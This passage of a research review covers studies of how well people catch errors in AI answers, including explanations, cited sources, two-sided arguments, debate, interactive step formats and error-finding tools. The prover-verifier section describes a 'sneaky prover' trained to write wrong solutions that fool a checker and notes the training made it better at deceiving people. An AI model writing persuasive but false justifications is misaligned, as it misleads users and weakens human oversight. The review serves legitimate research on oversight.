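The letters stand for false positive, true negative, false negative and true positive. The table gives the scores for a reader who accepts every answer and for two models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Tulu 3.1 is an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 is much larger.

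| Cell | AI answer | Judged without the justification | Reader who accepts everything | Tulu 3.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0.506 | 0.073 |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 0.768 | 0.263 |
| FN | Right | Rejected | 1 | 0.898 | 0.950 |
| TP | Right | Accepted | 1 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| v_bal | | | 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.569 |

A reader who accepts every answer judges all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, so the score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. This score is the same however accurate the AI is, whereas the reader's ordinary accuracy would rise with the AI's. A reader who rejects every answer also scores 0.5.

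### The check with students

Nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' results come from three language models acting as raters (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). To check whether the models could replace people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without.

The students' accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. The difference is about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it isn't good evidence that justifications did harm, but they didn't help much. These students had passed a screening test that included finding errors in AI solutions, so they may have needed less help than most people.

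Agreement between the raters and the students, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call a value of 0.5 moderate, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as high. The check also covered only mathematics, while three of the five datasets in the main study consist of factual questions.

Another problem is that the raters could write up to 256 tokens of reasoning when they judged an answer without its justification, but had to reply immediately when they saw the justification. The researchers chose this combination because it came closest to the students' judgments. But if a rater rejects a wrong answer without the justification and accepts the answer with it, the justification may have misled the rater, or the rater may have failed because it had no chance to reason first.

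### Accuracy and verifiability

Zhu and colleagues compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones did not have more checkable justifications. On GSM8K, the three least accurate models got 75% to 88% of the answers right, and their justifications scored between 0.76 and 0.80. The other four got 93% to 98% right, but their justifications scored between 0.57 and 0.65. The scores differed mostly in the two cells for wrong answers.

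Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is a clear exception to this trend on MATH500, the set of competition problems, although the paper describes the trend as consistent across all five datasets. Maverick got 90% of the answers right, far more than the three models that were least accurate on GSM8K, and also had the best score of all seven models, 0.833.

A model may score low without writing worse justifications. A better model no longer makes the obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice whatever the justification. There are also few of them. Qwen3 got only 2% of the MATH500 answers wrong, yet those answers determine half of its score.

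Users of the more accurate model may not miss more errors overall, even though raters accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. On GSM8K, about 4 in 100 of DeepSeek-V3's answers were wrong, and raters accepted between 74% and 93% of those, depending on the condition. That leaves 3 to 4 undetected errors per 100 answers. Tulu 3.1 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100, and raters accepted between 23% and 49% of them, which leaves 3 to 6 undetected errors. The more accurate model is at least as safe for someone who accepts whatever looks right, but reading its justifications protects them less.

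Training may also make errors harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues studied Tulu 3.1 at different stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, raters who saw its justifications on GSM8K caught 72% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. After further training on which answers people prefer, raters caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues think this further training makes the justifications for wrong answers more fluent and convincing. But it also raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 82%, so the model was making different mistakes, which may have been harder to spot.

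### Two methods that helped

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications of three small models without changing the answers. Numbered steps, a more professional style and simpler language all lowered the scores on GSM8K and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making the least confident answers sound uncertain made little difference, which seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' result. One reason may be that Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the wording was more informative. Another may be that their participants knew little about the subjects, while Zhu and colleagues' raters could often judge an answer for themselves.

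Two methods did improve the scores, and both add information that the original justification lacks:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase** compares a response with several alternative responses to the same question. A model notes where they disagree, then rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps.
- **Oracle-rephrase** splits the justification into separate claims and has a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each one. The rewritten justification has a visible note next to every claim that is wrong or can't be verified.

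Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score for all three models on both mathematics datasets, by 0.024 to 0.083. It didn't reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because disagreement between responses is a better sign of a calculation error than of a misremembered fact. Oracle-rephrase raised the score for all three models on both factual datasets where the researchers tested it, by 0.026 to 0.086.

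These gains are modest, and only language models rated the rewritten justifications. In the second method, a note that a claim is false is advice from a second AI, so a reader who rejects the answer because of it may be trusting Claude rather than checking the argument. If Claude is reliable enough to mark the claims, it might be simpler to ask Claude the original question.

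## Ways to make an AI answer easier to check

### Passages from a source

An explanation gives people the AI's argument, while a source lets them compare the answer with text the AI didn't write. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested both on claims that crowd workers had designed to fool people. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each of 80 people judged 20 claims, half of them true. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim, and others saw GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation based on the same paragraphs.

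GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. For every group, including those that never saw the verdict, the table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where it was right and claims where it was wrong.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
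| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), and explanations took 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But people who read explanations accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages when

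87p + 35(1 − p) > 79p + 54(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 70%. This threshold is imprecise, because each group had 16 people and made only about 70 judgments of claims with a wrong verdict.

Si and colleagues call it redundant to show people both passages and explanations. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only passages, though the groups were so small that only a large difference would have been detectable.

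Passages help only if the search finds the right ones. The ten paragraphs contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims. When some of that evidence was missing, people made more mistakes, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%.

### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a dataset that an AI had extracted from documents. Their 162 participants read answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found, based on three news articles about endangered animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation from a language model.

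| Support | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are estimates that follow from the others if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In that case,

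wrong answers accepted = (all answers accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who read explanations were much worse at catching errors. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. At these rates, people who read explanations would miss about 60 errors and reject about 17 right answers, while people who read three paragraphs would miss about 19 errors but reject about 140 right answers. Which is better depends on whether missing an error is worse than having to recheck several right answers.

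The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. It still sometimes objected to wrong answers. An AI instructed to look for errors might have done better, so the 60% applies to a supposed checker biased towards approval.

The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, from 4.1 with the full article to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

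Accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short answers, such as a location, it was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. Three paragraphs may omit part of a list, and people shown three paragraphs tended to reject such answers.

### Links that few people open

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who had not opened the supporting information. Outside an experiment, many people might not open it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

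| Added to Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Minutes when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 1.44 |

People who saw only Theta's answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Theta's wrong answers probably often matched what people already believed, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly.

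Unlike explanations, sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But people opened a link for only 22% to 28% of the answers that had links. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would make wrong answers seem more credible too if nobody opened the links.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. But AI systems sometimes cite sources that don't exist or don't support the answer. Readers may notice this if they open the link, but if they only see that the answer has one, they will be more confident for no good reason.

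### Contradictions as a warning

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share only about half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The evidence is limited because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, and the three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

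Written comments collected by Si and colleagues also suggest that people use contradictions to spot wrong answers. When people who saw only an explanation correctly overruled it, a contradiction was the reason in 41% of cases. For example, GPT-3.5 answered "false" to the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then confirmed both facts.

A program could highlight contradictions for readers who might miss them. The researchers who ran the Theta experiment recommend this but did not test it. Highlighting wouldn't help when an explanation is wrong but consistent, and better models probably contradict themselves less often.

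### Arguments on both sides

People may also notice a weak argument more easily if they can compare it with the opposing one. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. GPT-3.5 made two points against the claim about Neptune that few readers would find convincing. It argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited because further missions have been proposed, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradict the claim that it has more than 13.

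Arguments on both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right. At these rates, the arguments on both sides would be better overall only if the AI were right less than 60% of the time. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study had a similar drawback, since people accepted fewer right answers than with a supporting explanation.

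GPT-3.5 could sometimes make a good case for a false claim by inventing a fact. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, while the argument for it repeated that he ranks third. A reader who doesn't know the ranking has to look it up to tell which argument is wrong.

In about 27% of cases, people decided by noticing that GPT-3.5 had argued for the same answer twice instead of arguing for each side. A more capable model would probably argue decently for either side, so people would lose this cue.

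Other studies of opposing arguments reached different results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a long passage write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Excerpts from the passage made readers who hadn't read all of it more accurate, but the arguments did not.

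Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models debate questions about a passage over several rounds. Human judges who could not read the passage got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate.

Unlike in Parrish and colleagues' study, language models wrote the debates, each side could reply to the other, and a program marked which quotations really came from the passage. The two studies don't show which difference mattered most. The marked quotations are a good candidate because they gave judges some reliable evidence, as the excerpts did for Parrish and colleagues' readers.

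The studies also used different comparisons. Khan and colleagues' 60% is the accuracy of people who saw no evidence. GPT-3.5's arguments also helped compared with no evidence, raising accuracy from 59% to roughly 69%. They look unsuccessful mainly because people did at least as well with the Wikipedia passages.

### Steps that people can click through

A long solution may be hard to check simply because of its layout. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, presented solutions to grade-school math problems in four formats: ordinary text, text divided into steps that people could click through, lines of simplified code, and a graph with arrows connecting each number to the results that depended on it.

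One problem is to find the area of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In a graph of the solution, arrows would lead from "10 tiles" and "6 inches" to "60 inches" and then to "5 feet". If the solution skipped the conversion to feet, a reader could see an arrow running straight from inches to an area in square feet. Entailment trees make missing steps visible in a similar way.

The researchers tested the formats with 125 undergraduates. Each student saw ten solutions in one format, judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

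| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text, but the three did not differ significantly from one another, so the result is weak evidence for graphs in particular. The interactive versions also added a summary of the problem and a consistent color for each quantity, which might have helped without any interaction. No two formats differed significantly in the time people took. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake.

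### False alarms in the math experiment

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that someone who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, better than the average with any format. Each person saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one, from a pool of 450 faulty and 50 correct solutions.

Overall accuracy is

0.9 × (faulty solutions recognized) + 0.1 × (correct solutions accepted)

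The graph's overall score of 85.6% doesn't show whether people read the solutions carefully or were just suspicious of them. They could have reached it by accepting every correct solution and recognizing 84% of the faulty ones, or by rejecting every correct solution and recognizing 95% of the faulty ones.

The data on faulty steps are better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and people couldn't have identified the faulty one 85% of the time by guessing. The interactive formats evidently helped people find errors, but each format had only about 31 judgments of correct solutions, too few to measure well how often people saw errors that weren't there.

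False alarms matter much more in ordinary use. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and readers catch most of its errors but also reject 20% of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, they would reject 19 right ones and about 4 wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues explain that a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person, which they considered too tiring. But they could have shown each person five correct and five faulty solutions, and varied the error types between people.

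### Finding errors in long traces

A reasoning trace for a hard problem can have a hundred steps, many of which correct earlier ones. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag to help people find errors in such traces. It works in three stages:

1. A language model divides the trace into sentences, decides which ones can be checked, and identifies the earlier statements that each depends on.
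2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence on factual claims.
3. A language model translates each logical step into formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows.

The tool then draws the trace as a diagram, marking suspected errors and the later steps that depend on them in red. One mathematics student, checking a trace with 97 steps, started at the final answer and followed the red lines back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. In another trace, a participant noticed that the model first gave a baseball statistic with the words "I'm not sure" and later used it as an established fact.

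The automatic error detection produces many false alarms. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it found 80% of the errors that human annotators marked, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its warnings were correct.

Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms in order to find more errors, because a missed error forces people to search the whole trace, while a false alarm takes only a quick check. This is reasonable if people check each warning, but people who learn that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them.

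Part of the problem is that the solver rejects any step with an unstated assumption. It would reject the crowd worker's rationale about race tracks and yards, and most readers would not want a warning about that.

Sixteen people tried the tool and rated its help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7 on average. These ratings are opinions from interviews. An experiment to test whether the tool helps would have to compare how many errors are found by people who use it and by people who read the plain trace.

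### Making people think before they accept advice

The remedies described so far change what people see, but people may still accept an answer without looking at the evidence. Cognitive forcing changes the procedure so that they have to engage with the question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions of this with 199 people. In one, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's advice. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked for it.

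These procedures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but they take more time and effort, and people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its design by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective one. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from the procedures.

Making people think first (cognitive forcing) can't make up for knowledge they lack. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who overrode a model on exam questions were right even less often than the model. Cognitive forcing is more promising when people could find the error themselves but normally don't try, as with the apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

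### Training models to write checkable solutions

Zhu and colleagues' rephrasing methods improve a justification after a model has written it. Another possibility is to train the model to write more checkable text in the first place. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this for grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles:

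- **The helpful prover** gets a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- **The sneaky prover** gets a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

For the problem about the baker, a helpful solution might show just the two calculations that lead to 26. A sneaky one might hide a false step in a longer argument and end with 28. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution and becomes harder to fool, so the provers have to adapt. After several rounds, the helpful prover should write solutions in which even a weak verifier can confirm each step.

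The researchers also had people check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Training against a small model therefore produced text that people could check more easily, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, although that model's solutions became harder for people to check. The method also needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

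### Traces that weaker models can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how useful current models' reasoning traces are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and LSAT questions. They gave a small model the first part of a trace, had it finish the problem and checked its answer. A trace scores well if the small model is often right across all the lengths tested, from the first 2% of the trace to the full trace.

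The most accurate of the 12 models, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh on this measure. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models, and concludes that the two tend to conflict. But Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for usefulness and third for accuracy. The correlation between the two rankings is only about −0.17, so the conflict is far from inevitable.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether small models could tell correct traces from wrong ones. For mathematics, the small models' warnings were more reliable for models whose traces had scored well, with a correlation of about 0.9. For the science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length, perhaps because a small model can recheck a calculation but can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned.

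Longer traces tended to be more useful to the small models, perhaps because they leave out fewer steps. No people took part in this study, so the result may not hold for people. Participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found short summaries easier to follow than raw traces.
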